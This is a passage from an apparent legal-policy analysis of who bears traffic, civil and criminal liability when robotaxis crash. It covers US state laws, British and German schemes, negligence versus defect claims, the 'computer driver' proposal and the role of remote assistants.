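A notice is also weak evidence for an injured person. It creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute that the violation happened, as Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* shows. The cyclist's lawyer would still want a notice because it records what a police officer saw, but it would not replace proof of negligence or a defect. AB 1777's only rule on who pays for a crash is the $5 million security requirement, and the law does not make bad driving by an ADS a crime.

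The law imposes some duties that don't depend on anyone's fault. A manufacturer of driverless cars must have a person answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and that person must be able to stop the car or have it moved. If officials order vehicles out of an area, the manufacturer must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

It is unclear how many notices police have issued. The most visible enforcement in these months was the DMV's freeway ban on Waymo in November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the DMV justified the ban by calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026). California's restriction therefore also changed service in places where its DMV has no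 authority. In Texas, the same incidents would have justified a restriction only if they were likely to cause serious bodily injury, and Waymo would first have had a chance to correct the problem.

California has since added a fine for a narrower violation. Under SB 1246, local authorities can fine a company up to $10,000 if its robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires stronger operator support from 2028.

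Cities can charge parking tickets to a vehicle's registered owner without asking who drove it, so they needed no new law to ticket robotaxis. Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, with fines totaling nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets*. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company had been fined $9,325 for parking violations in that city by July, including 64 in tow-away zones. These fines reach the right company, but they average roughly $120 each in San Francisco, and the cars keep parking illegally.

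### Oklahoma and Alabama

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, says Oklahoma makes the computer itself responsible. This worries him, understandably, since a computer has no money and cannot go to prison.

The description is probably too broad. Oklahoma's 2022 law appears to follow a template that several states have adopted, under which an engaged ADS counts as the driver when assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. That limited definition lets an officer judge whether the car ran a red light, but it does not make the computer the only party that can owe damages. Koopman's criticism is stronger on penalties, because an officer who finds a violation has nobody to punish unless another provision names a company to receive the ticket, as Texas law does. Anyone with a case in Oklahoma would need to check the current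 code for both the limiting phrase and who receives the citation.

Alabama's 2019 law deals mainly with trucks and other large commercial vehicles, so it probably does not cover an ordinary robotaxi. It does recognize a *remote driver*, a person outside the vehicle who can drive it through a communications link. If a remote driver steers a truck into another car, the case looks much like an ordinary one, because a jury can judge how carefully she drove and her employer may be vicariously liable. That reasoning does not extend to a remote worker who only advises the system.

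### Why a traffic definition is not a rule on damages

The most common mistake with these laws is to assume that whoever they define as the "operator" must pay for the crash. A claimant might have read the old Texas law and concluded that the owner of the automated driving system owed damages for every crash, although the law made the owner the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic laws. A company might read the new Texas law and conclude that only its software is responsible.

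Traffic law and tort law can hold different parties responsible even when a human drives. If a florist's employee runs a red light in the shop's van and hits a cyclist, the employee gets the ticket, but the florist may have to pay the cyclist.

A traffic violation can also matter in a damages case. Under a doctrine called *negligence per se*, many courts treat breaking a safety law as negligence, or as evidence of it, if lawmakers meant the law to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. This is simple to apply to a human driver who runs a red light. In Texas, however, a robotaxi's operator is a computer program, so an injured cyclist's lawyer must still explain why the program's violation counts as the company's. A judge could reason that the company that receives the citation should also be responsible for the violation in a damages case, but SB 2807 doesn't require that conclusion.

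State definitions of the driver may not last. Conflicting federal safety regulations override AB 1777, and bills in Congress could displace more state law.

### Britain and Germany wrote separate rules on damages

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities between companies. An *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the developer or the carmaker, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators can fine either company, order it to correct a problem, or withdraw its authorisation or licence, and these powers largely replace traffic tickets.

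The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or incomplete safety information, and the offense is more serious if someone then dies or is badly hurt. Senior managers can be prosecuted too. If such a law had applied to Cruise, its misleading account of the San Francisco crash would have been the central issue.

The separate 2018 statute covers damages and makes the motor insurer pay first. The cyclist would have to show that the car caused the crash while driving itself. He would not need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. His missing lights could still reduce the payment.

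Much of the British scheme is not yet operating because the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. The 2018 insurance rule covers only vehicles the government has recognized as self-driving, so its practical value depends on that timetable.

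Germany's law on driverless vehicles has been in force since July 2021, and the government issued the detailed rules in 2022. The most important party for an injured person is the *keeper* (*Halter*), who runs the vehicle at its own expense and controls its use. For a robotaxi, this would usually be the fleet company. German keepers were strictly liable for injuries long before automation, so lawmakers didn't need to decide whether software can be negligent. For crashes involving autonomous driving, they doubled the usual limit, so a keeper owes up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one crash. A victim who can prove fault may claim more.

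A German robotaxi must also have a *technical supervisor*, a human who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch it constantly. The law gives the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer separate duties, and authorities can fine them for some breaches. Only people can be convicted of crimes under German law, though companies can face administrative fines. To start a service, a company needs a federal permit for the vehicle and a state's approval for the area where it will run. Although the law was already in place, most German projects still carried a safety driver as late as 2025.

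Germany's rule is the simplest for the cyclist because he can claim from the keeper without discussing software. But the keeper may not be the developer. If a city bus company ran the cars, the company would owe him the money and would itself have to recover it from the developer.

The table compares the six laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Place | Party named | Traffic penalties | Civil damages | Criminal guilt | Permits and status |
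|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The ADS is the operator | Settled: citations go to the authorization holder, or to the owner if there is none | Not settled, apart from an insurance duty | Only for operating without an authorization or emergency plan | Authorization enforceable since May 28, 2026 |
| California | The operator is whoever engages the system, but most duties fall on the manufacturer | Partly settled: notices go to the manufacturer, with no set fine | Not settled, apart from $5 million in security | Not settled | DMV can restrict or revoke permits; notices began July 1, 2026 |
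| Oklahoma | The ADS, apparently for traffic compliance | Partly settled: the ADS's driving is judged, but who pays needs checking | Apparently left to tort law | Apparently left to ordinary criminal law | In force since 2022 |
| Alabama | A remote driver, where a person drives from outside | Probably the remote driver while she drives | Apparently left to tort law | Apparently left to ordinary criminal law | In force since 2019, mainly for large commercial vehicles |
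| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity and, for robotaxis, a licensed operator | Settled: mostly regulators' sanctions on companies | Settled: the insurer pays first, under the 2018 statute | Partly settled: offenses for false or missing safety information | Full operation planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | The keeper, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer, each with separate duties | Partly settled: fines for breaching those duties | Settled: the keeper is strictly liable, up to a limit | Ordinary criminal law, for humans only | In force since 2021; needs vehicle and area approval |

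## Choosing between a negligence claim and a defect claim

An injured person still has to decide what to accuse the robotaxi company of, whoever a statute names as the driver. Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco enters an intersection three seconds after its light turns red and hits a cyclist crossing on green, who breaks his leg and loses $200,000. The company that developed the ADS also runs the service, no remote worker was helping the car, and the cyclist did nothing wrong.

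His lawyer can make three kinds of claim about this crash. A *design-defect claim* is that the ADS is an unsafe product. A *company-negligence claim* is that people at the company were careless when they designed, tested or ran the service. A *negligent-driving claim* is that the ADS drove worse than a careful human would have, and that the company must pay even if nobody there was careless. Courts have long accepted design-defect and company-negligence claims against manufacturers. The negligent-driving claim has no settled legal basis, and two scholars, William Widen and Philip Koopman, want legislatures to give it one.

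| | Design defect | Company negligence | Negligent driving by the ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he must prove | The design fails a legal test for safety and caused the crash | Staff failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the crash | A careful human would have stopped, and the failure to stop caused the injury |
| Main evidence | Sensor data, software versions, training and test records | Test reports, earlier incidents, maintenance records, staff testimony | Video, signal timing, witnesses |
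| Experts | Software and sensor engineers, unless jurors can judge the failure themselves | A safety engineer who can say what careful companies do | Perhaps a crash reconstruction expert, often nobody |
| Likely defense | The benefits outweigh the risks, and no safer design was feasible | We tested properly and could not have foreseen this | Software cannot be negligent, or a careful human would have crashed too |
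| Relative cost | Usually highest | High, because the company holds the evidence | Lowest |

California allows lawyers to plead several theories together, and *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026), a guide for claimants' lawyers, recommends doing so. The choice between negligence and defect is therefore mostly about which claim to spend money on.

### The two tests for a defective design

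In California, a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, the product must be at least as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a 1994 case against General Motors, the California Supreme Court reserved this test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. The company would argue that jurors have no everyday experience of how a machine-learning system detects a traffic light in low sun. The cyclist's lawyer would reply that jurors only have to judge what the car did, and that everyone expects a robotaxi to stop at a red light. The lawyer's argument is strong here, but it would be weaker if the car had misjudged a gap while merging.

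Under the *risk-utility test*, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. They consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, and whether a safer alternative was feasible. California makes this easier for claimants than many states do. Once the cyclist shows that the design caused his injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, he would have to show a reasonable alternative design himself.

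The company's best argument under this test is its overall safety record, which may make the design worth having despite an occasional mistake. The cyclist's lawyer can respond by defining the product more narrowly. Cowan says a claimant can treat the product as the whole ADS, only the software and sensors, or the way the company fitted them into a particular car. Software that drives through red lights benefits nobody, even if the fleet as a whole prevents many crashes.

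He warns lawyers not to call the ride or the service the product, because that could turn the case back into a negligence claim. The company may want to make that argument itself, because strict product liability developed around sellers, and a robotaxi company usually keeps its cars and sells rides in them. The cyclist has a good answer in California, where courts have long applied strict liability to businesses that rent out products, but other states may differ.

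A safer alternative design is much harder to show for learned software than for a mechanical part. If a brake pedal snaps, an engineer can test a thicker one. A neural network's response to a traffic light depends on a vast number of numerical settings that the computer adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote a faulty instruction that an expert could point to. The cyclist's expert would have to:

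1. work out why the car went, for instance because it missed the light, misread it or matched it to the wrong lane;
2. propose a change, such as more training examples with low sun, another sensor, or a hand-written rule that stops the car at any red light;
3. show that the changed system would have stopped at this intersection;
4. show that the change would not cause new crashes, for instance by making the car brake suddenly at green lights.

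Retraining and retesting the system would take data, simulators and computing power that mostly belong to the defendant.

Some evidence can make a safer design easier to prove. If the company's next software release stops correctly in the same scene, that release is evidence of a safer design. California courts admit evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases, although federal rules generally exclude it as proof of a defect. The company's files may also help. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, written for engineers, advises developers to ask which alternative designs could do the same job and to check how darkness and bad weather affect the system. A developer that follows this sensible advice may leave a written list of safer designs it rejected. A red light is an easy case because a hand-written rule is an obvious alternative. An expert would find it much harder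 to say which rule would have produced a better merge.

### Carelessness inside the company

To prove the company negligent, the cyclist's lawyer would look for a decision that a careful company would not have made. Perhaps engineers knew that the cars had run other red lights in low sun and kept them driving at that hour, or managers released an update without repeating the traffic-light tests. Cowan suggests similar accusations, including inadequate checks before deployment, poor supervision of remote assistance, and ignoring earlier incidents. People can be negligent in how they use a system even if it works as designed. Cowan considers defect claims narrower and harder to prove, so he would build the case around the company's conduct.

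The company holds almost all the evidence about that conduct. Cowan tells lawyers to send a letter immediately demanding that the company preserve sensor data, video, remote-assistance logs and its own investigation reports, and then to question the employees who know most about software updates, inspections and incident response. He expects companies to object that the material is secret, and says the objection has some merit for trade secrets. The usual solution is a court order that lets the lawyers see the documents but not publish them.

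The company may not hand over all the evidence. Smith (2026) recalls in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that Tesla insisted for years that it lacked key data about a fatal Autopilot crash, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. A negligence claim against the company can therefore also be expensive, even though nobody has to explain how a neural network reads a traffic light.

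The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") might save the cyclist some of this work. It allows jurors to infer negligence from the accident alone if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues for using this inference when a robot crashes and nobody can say why. Casey quotes William Prosser, a leading authority on tort law, who wrote that the inference may arise even where an accident is "more or less a mystery".

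The control requirement fits a robotaxi well because nobody but the company was driving or maintaining the car. It is less clear that running a red light implies carelessness. The company would say that even careful developers release software with mistakes. If other companies' cars almost never run red lights, the cyclist could point to that record, and a jury may reasonably suspect that this company skipped a precaution. Even then, jurors may decline to infer carelessness.

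He can also rely on the traffic law that the car broke. Red-light laws exist to prevent this kind of crash, so a court could treat the violation as negligence per se, but only if it counts as the company's violation. The notices that California police can now send to manufacturers could help him, because they link an official record of the violation to the company. Sweat (2026), in *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles*, calls these notices "official evidence of fault", which is too strong because the manufacturer can dispute them.

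### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticized Oklahoma's law, think that the cyclist should not need any of this. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a new legal category, the *computer driver*. An injured person could then bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer for harm that the system's negligent driving caused. (By "manufacturer" they mean the company that produced the driving system, which is usually the developer.)

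The "computer driver" is a legal fiction, so nobody has to believe that software is a person or can be careless the way a distracted human can. Under the standard in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023), a court or jury may find negligence whenever the computer driver "failed to imitate or exceed the level of care" expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The words "attentive and unimpaired" matter because many human drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) compares the computer driver with a reasonable driver, explicitly not an average one, so a company could not defend itself by showing that many people run the same red light.

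On this view, the manufacturer would pay because it is the party that most needs an incentive to make the system safe. It would keep the usual defenses, including comparative fault. Product liability would remain for more traditional defects, such as a lidar unit that catches fire.

Widen and Koopman also want to preserve the division of work in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and states regulate drivers. When software replaces the driver, it is unclear whether the software counts as equipment or as a driver. Calling it a driver lets the states keep deciding liability for its mistakes and avoids rewriting a large body of law.

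Widen compares the idea to electronic signatures. For centuries, some contracts needed a signature on paper. Legislatures declared that electronic signatures counted too, rather than leaving courts to decide the question state by state, which could have taken years. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, he points out that businesses wanted certainty about their contracts but have no such interest in making their own liability clear.

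The practical argument for a negligence claim is that it costs less than proving a defect. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* gives the example of a streetcar driver who mistakes a red light for green, accelerates and hits someone. The victim can sue over the driver's negligence and hold the employer liable without anyone examining the driver's brain to find out why he made the mistake. Koopman thinks it equally unnecessary to examine a robotaxi's software, and calls product liability "simply the wrong tool for the job". He told the Center for Auto Safety that proving a design defect makes no sense in more than 90% of crashes, and perhaps more than 99%, because the expert analysis would cost more than the victim could recover.

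Those percentages are a guess, but the point is convincing for ordinary injuries. The red-light crash, which Koopman also uses, is a less convincing example. He accepts that a victim may win a product case cheaply when the facts are so obvious that a jury will side with the victim. A video of a car running a red light comes close to that, at least in California. Treating the computer as a driver would make a bigger difference in a crash where two vehicles drifted together and jurors had to decide whose driving was worse.

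A computer-driver statute would also clarify what a victim must show before the insurer pays. Widen told Washington legislators that their bill did not specify this. If the policy covers only what the company legally owes, and the company owes nothing without a design defect, the cyclist may face the same technical dispute with the insurer. Under a computer-driver statute, he could instead show that the robotaxi ran the red light.

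In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen argues that a company can't excuse negligent driving by pointing to the many crashes its cars have prevented. Even if automation eliminated 90% of accidents, he would make the manufacturer pay for any of the remaining 10% in which the car drove as badly as a negligent human. The same rule applies to human drivers, since thirty years without a crash does not excuse running a red light. Koopman and Widen likewise treat avoiding negligent driving as a separate safety requirement from having a better record than humans overall.

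Greenberg Traurig wrote in May 2026 that scholars were debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard and that some rulings had imposed strict liability, but that no legislature had enacted either.

### Are robotaxi companies immune from negligence suits?

Koopman goes further, writing that under current law companies deploying this technology are "immune to tort negligence lawsuits" because that kind of negligence applies to people, not products. If he were right, the cyclist would have only his defect claim.

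A company can be negligent, because it is a legal person and acts through its staff, and either can be careless. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that vehicle manufacturers may be liable for their own negligence, although claimants more often allege a defective product. Mobility Engineering argues that product liability will replace traditional negligence suits when the vehicle is the driver, but the first product claim it lists is itself based on negligence and covers makers that design a product without reasonable care. Koopman, who says he is not a lawyer, seems to have mistaken a real gap in the law for a general immunity from negligence claims.

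The pleadings contradict him too. Jenifer Hanki, the San Francisco cyclist who hit a Waymo's open door, filed her complaint in June 2025. Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) accuses Waymo and Alphabet of negligence in the "ownership, design, operation, deployment, supervision, and control" of their cars. It alleges that one Waymo dropped off passengers in a no-stopping zone beside a bicycle lane, and that the company designed its software to allow this. It also claims negligence per se, citing California laws on stopping, blocking bicycle lanes and opening doors into traffic. Her strict liability claim follows the risk-utility test, alleging that the dangers outweighed the benefits and that feasible alternatives existed. She also accuses the companies of battery and of intentionally causing emotional distress, which will be much harder to prove.

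In one line of the complaint, her lawyers attribute her injuries to the negligent conduct of the defendants, their employees "and/or artificial intelligence systems" under their control. This comes close to a computer-driver claim, since they are in effect asking a court to treat the software's driving as negligent without waiting for a statute. Apparently, no ruling has been made on that theory in the case.

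In 2018, lawyers for Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had collided with a self-driving GM test car, alleged that the car "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane", according to Mobility Engineering. Widen told the Center for Auto Safety that GM admitted in its formal answer that the vehicle owed other road users a duty of care. He thinks this suggests that a victim could win without proving a design defect. The case is useful in negotiations but is a weak precedent in court, because GM settled before a judge decided whether a car can breach such a duty, and one company's admission does not bind another.

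Lawyers still expect both kinds of claim. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, McGraw Hill's teaching note *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) named negligence and product liability as the likely grounds for a lawsuit.

Koopman is right on the narrower point that bad driving by an ADS does not by itself establish negligence, whereas a human driver's would. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) attribute this to the legal meaning of negligence as carelessness or inattention, which are states of mind that only humans have. The software's driving therefore fits neither a negligence claim nor a defect claim, although the company that built the software can still face such claims.

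Courts might close this gap without a statute. If a judge accepted Smith's view that the company drives, through "machine agents" as well as human ones, the company would be liable when its software ran a red light, much as it is liable for an employee's mistake. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to develop negligence step by step for the large AI models behind products such as chatbots. One step would extend the duty of care to some cases where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. That proposal concerns economic and emotional harm, so it does not directly cover physical injuries, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a car. Case law would develop slowly, however, because most crash cases settle and settlements do not set precedent.

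### Whether product law can adapt

Some scholars doubt that a new category is needed. In 2017 Webb described a split between optimists, who pointed out that tort law had absorbed new technologies since the industrial revolution, and pessimists, who expected all liability to shift to manufacturers and stunt the industry. Product law's broad tests give it some room to adapt. Sartor and colleagues argue that when a machine replaces a human, people reasonably expect it to do the task at least as safely as a human would. If a court adopts that expectation as its test for a defect, the design-defect claim and the computer-driver claim become almost the same, because jurors in both cases would ask whether a careful human would have stopped.

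That is a serious reply to Widen and Koopman, and it may be enough for the red-light crash in California. It helps less in a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, because the cyclist there needs an expert even if everyone agrees that the car drove badly. Courts would have to relax that requirement for driving software. They could, but a legislature could do it faster and for every crash at once.

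Both approaches depend on comparing the robotaxi with a human driver, which is awkward when the machine has abilities or weaknesses that humans lack, as in the Cruise crash of October 2023. In Koopman's reading of Cruise's public report, the robotaxi sped up by about eight miles per hour toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk, apparently predicting that she would be gone by the time it arrived. After another car threw her into its path, the robotaxi braked too late and stopped for only a tenth of a second before dragging her.

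A jury could easily find that a careful human would have slowed down for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The dragging is an even clearer case. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) points out that a human driver would probably have stopped. But Koopman says that the car could have avoided hitting her only by reacting at computer speed. Even an attentive human could not have done that, so the part of a negligent-driving claim that covers the initial impact might fail. A design-defect claim might still succeed if an expert could show that a feasible system would have kept track of her and braked in time. The human standard is therefore a minimum, and claimants who want the car judged by what a machine can do still need product law.

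The Waymo collision with the child raises a different problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation that covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo could argue that its car reacted faster than any human could have once the child was visible. The family could argue that a careful human would already have been driving more slowly outside a school. Both may be true, and the outcome would then depend on whether the jury judged the car's speed before the child appeared or its reaction afterward. A computer-driver statute would not settle that question, though juries have long faced similar ones about human drivers.

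Comparing a robotaxi with a careful human driver is least useful when a failure affects a whole fleet. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested help at so many dead traffic signals that its remote staff could not keep up, and the cars added to the gridlock. A juror might have seen any one of them as merely cautious, because a careful human also hesitates at a dark signal. But human drivers do not all wait for the same small group of people to answer. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee had warned about this kind of failure a year earlier. If the gridlock had delayed an ambulance and a patient had died, the family's lawyer would do better to ask why the company had not planned for an outage than how a careful human would have driven one of the cars.

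## Tracing the people who still influence the vehicle

Suppose the robotaxi in the red-light example had instead stopped at the intersection, unable to tell whether the light was red, and sent the question to a worker in another state. She glanced at the video and answered "green", and the car drove into the cyclist. She had no steering wheel or pedals, but the crash would not have happened without her answer. The argument that only the developer is left to blame assumes that no employee or contractor drives the car, and her job puts that assumption in doubt.

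### What remote assistants do

SAE International distinguishes remote drivers, who do the driving, from remote assistants, who only advise the ADS, much as California's rules do. Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas, explained SAE's definitions to the journalist Junko Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*.

Some of this work is trivial, such as checking whether a car is clean, but some is not. After a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists other tasks a remote assistant might perform, including interpreting the gestures of someone directing traffic and deciding whether a shape on the road is a person. For Koopman, the key issue is whether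 the worker's decision can hurt someone, not whether the worker has a steering wheel.

Much of the public information about the remote workers who assist these vehicles comes from companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who questioned seven of them in February 2026. The truck developer Aurora (2026) compared its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo replied on February 17 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. With more than 40 vehicles per agent, the agents could not watch every car continuously. About half of them worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendor companies.

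A typical exchange lasts seconds. The car sends a question, and an agent answers it and returns to a pool to wait for another car. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as 150 milliseconds from American centers and 250 from abroad. That delay hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for advice about a road closure, but it would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely.

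What the car does while it waits for a remote worker also matters. According to an essay from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, a car that keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe stop is properly classed as Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, the essay suggests that Level 3 is arguably the better label. The classification does not decide liability, but if the car is unsafe until the remote worker answers, that worker's role looks much more like driving.

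### A streetcar driver becomes an assistant

Koopman uses a thought experiment to show how little may separate the two jobs. It begins with his example of the streetcar driver who mistook a red light for green. The track does the steering, so she only stops and goes. Koopman then changes her job a little at a time:

1. She works on board, with an accelerator and a brake.
2. The company moves her to a remote center and gives her a video feed and the same controls.
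3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software now obeys most traffic lights by itself, while she watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure of a light, it stops the streetcar and displays a question: "Is this light green or red?"
6. She no longer watches the streetcar and connects only to answer that question. Her "go" is now one input among many to a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the streetcar whenever she presses it.
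7. The company changes her title to "remote assistant" and announces that she does not directly control, steer or drive the vehicle.

The last step in moving a person from driving a vehicle to advising it involves no technical change. Koopman sees no obvious point at which that person stops being a driver, except when the company says so. He concludes that anyone whose advice is likely to change a vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety should owe other road users a duty of care.

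Small changes can add up to a large one, so her responsibility may change even without an obvious line between steps. The most important change comes at step 6. Until then she is supposed to catch every mistake the software makes, including those it does not notice. Afterward she cannot fairly be held responsible for a red light that the software ran without asking her, but she is still responsible for what she told it. If she says "green" at a red light that she could plainly see, she has made the same mistake as the driver on board, with the same result. The new job title at step 7 does not remove that responsibility.

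### Waymo's answer, and two incidents that test it

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its automated driving system (ADS) is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". Its agents do not monitor cars and cannot start driving one. The ADS stays in control while it waits for an agent's answer and can reject advice it assesses as unsafe, and Waymo says it checks this in every software release. In one example Waymo gave, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

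Waymo acknowledged one exception, for cars that stop in a lane of a high-speed road. Specially trained staff in the United States can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training. It also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote program followed the industry's best-practice guide.

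The car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard when the car has its own evidence that the advice is wrong, as when Waymo's car could detect the cyclist. But a car requests help with the color of a light because it can't reliably identify the color, so it may have no good reason to reject a wrong answer.

This seems to have happened in San Francisco in January 2024. According to a copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection began to move forward on a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of it. Neither the rider nor the moped touched the car, and no injuries were reported. Waymo attributed the mistake to a remote operator's incorrect command, according to a Forbes article by Brad Templeton that Koopman quotes.

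NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., which the agency is investigating as HWY26FH007. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

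The software acted correctly until a human agent gave it a wrong answer, which it then followed. All seven companies had claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and Senator Markey's office says this case casts doubt on that claim. The doubt is justified, although one case isn't enough to tell how often the safeguard fails. The agent was in the United States, so moving the work back from the Philippines would not have prevented this mistake.

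Waymo could have provided better evidence. Markey asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo declined, calling the information confidential, and pointed out that it does not redact the accounts in its crash reports to NHTSA. But those reports don't cover incidents without a crash, such as a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

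The NTSB's account, dated March 3, 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The agency has since added another school-bus incident, from March 25, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet said the detailed report would take one to two years, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

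The software may also be at fault. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a check on whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had updated its software in November 2025 to stop the cars from passing school buses, but most of the incidents happened after the update. The Novi agent's mistake explains one of them. A lawyer with a school-bus case should therefore get the remote-assistance logs before deciding whether to blame a person, the software or both.

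### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its robotaxis. In a letter to Markey, Tesla says this happens only in rare cases, after every other intervention has failed. Remote workers can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They are all Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto.

By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes with a remote human in control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a remote worker drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026, a worker trying to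 get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph, injuring nobody. It was the first crash Tesla formally coded as remote operation.

Every remote intervention in these crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky the practice is.

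For liability, though, Tesla's cases are simpler than Waymo's, because an employee who steers the car is driving it. If the worker in Houston had hit a cyclist, the cyclist could have claimed that the worker drove carelessly and that Tesla was vicariously liable for her, as the florist is for the driver of the van. Texas traffic law leaves remote workers out of its definition of a human driver, but that does not abolish the claim.

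Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of help a car received. Yoshida describes a Tesla robotaxi that drove into a construction zone in Austin. The passenger called a support worker, who said she could see what was happening. The car then took about four minutes to back up, move forward and get out, and Yoshida could not tell who, if anyone, was driving it remotely. Tesla says it logs every remote action, so a court could find out.

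### The Tempe prosecution and the moral crumple zone

A company may pay the damages while one of its workers is held criminally responsible. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

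Uber had made mistakes too. Its system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors.

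Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. That person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she could have watched the road and braked. But people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had left her to supervise the car alone.

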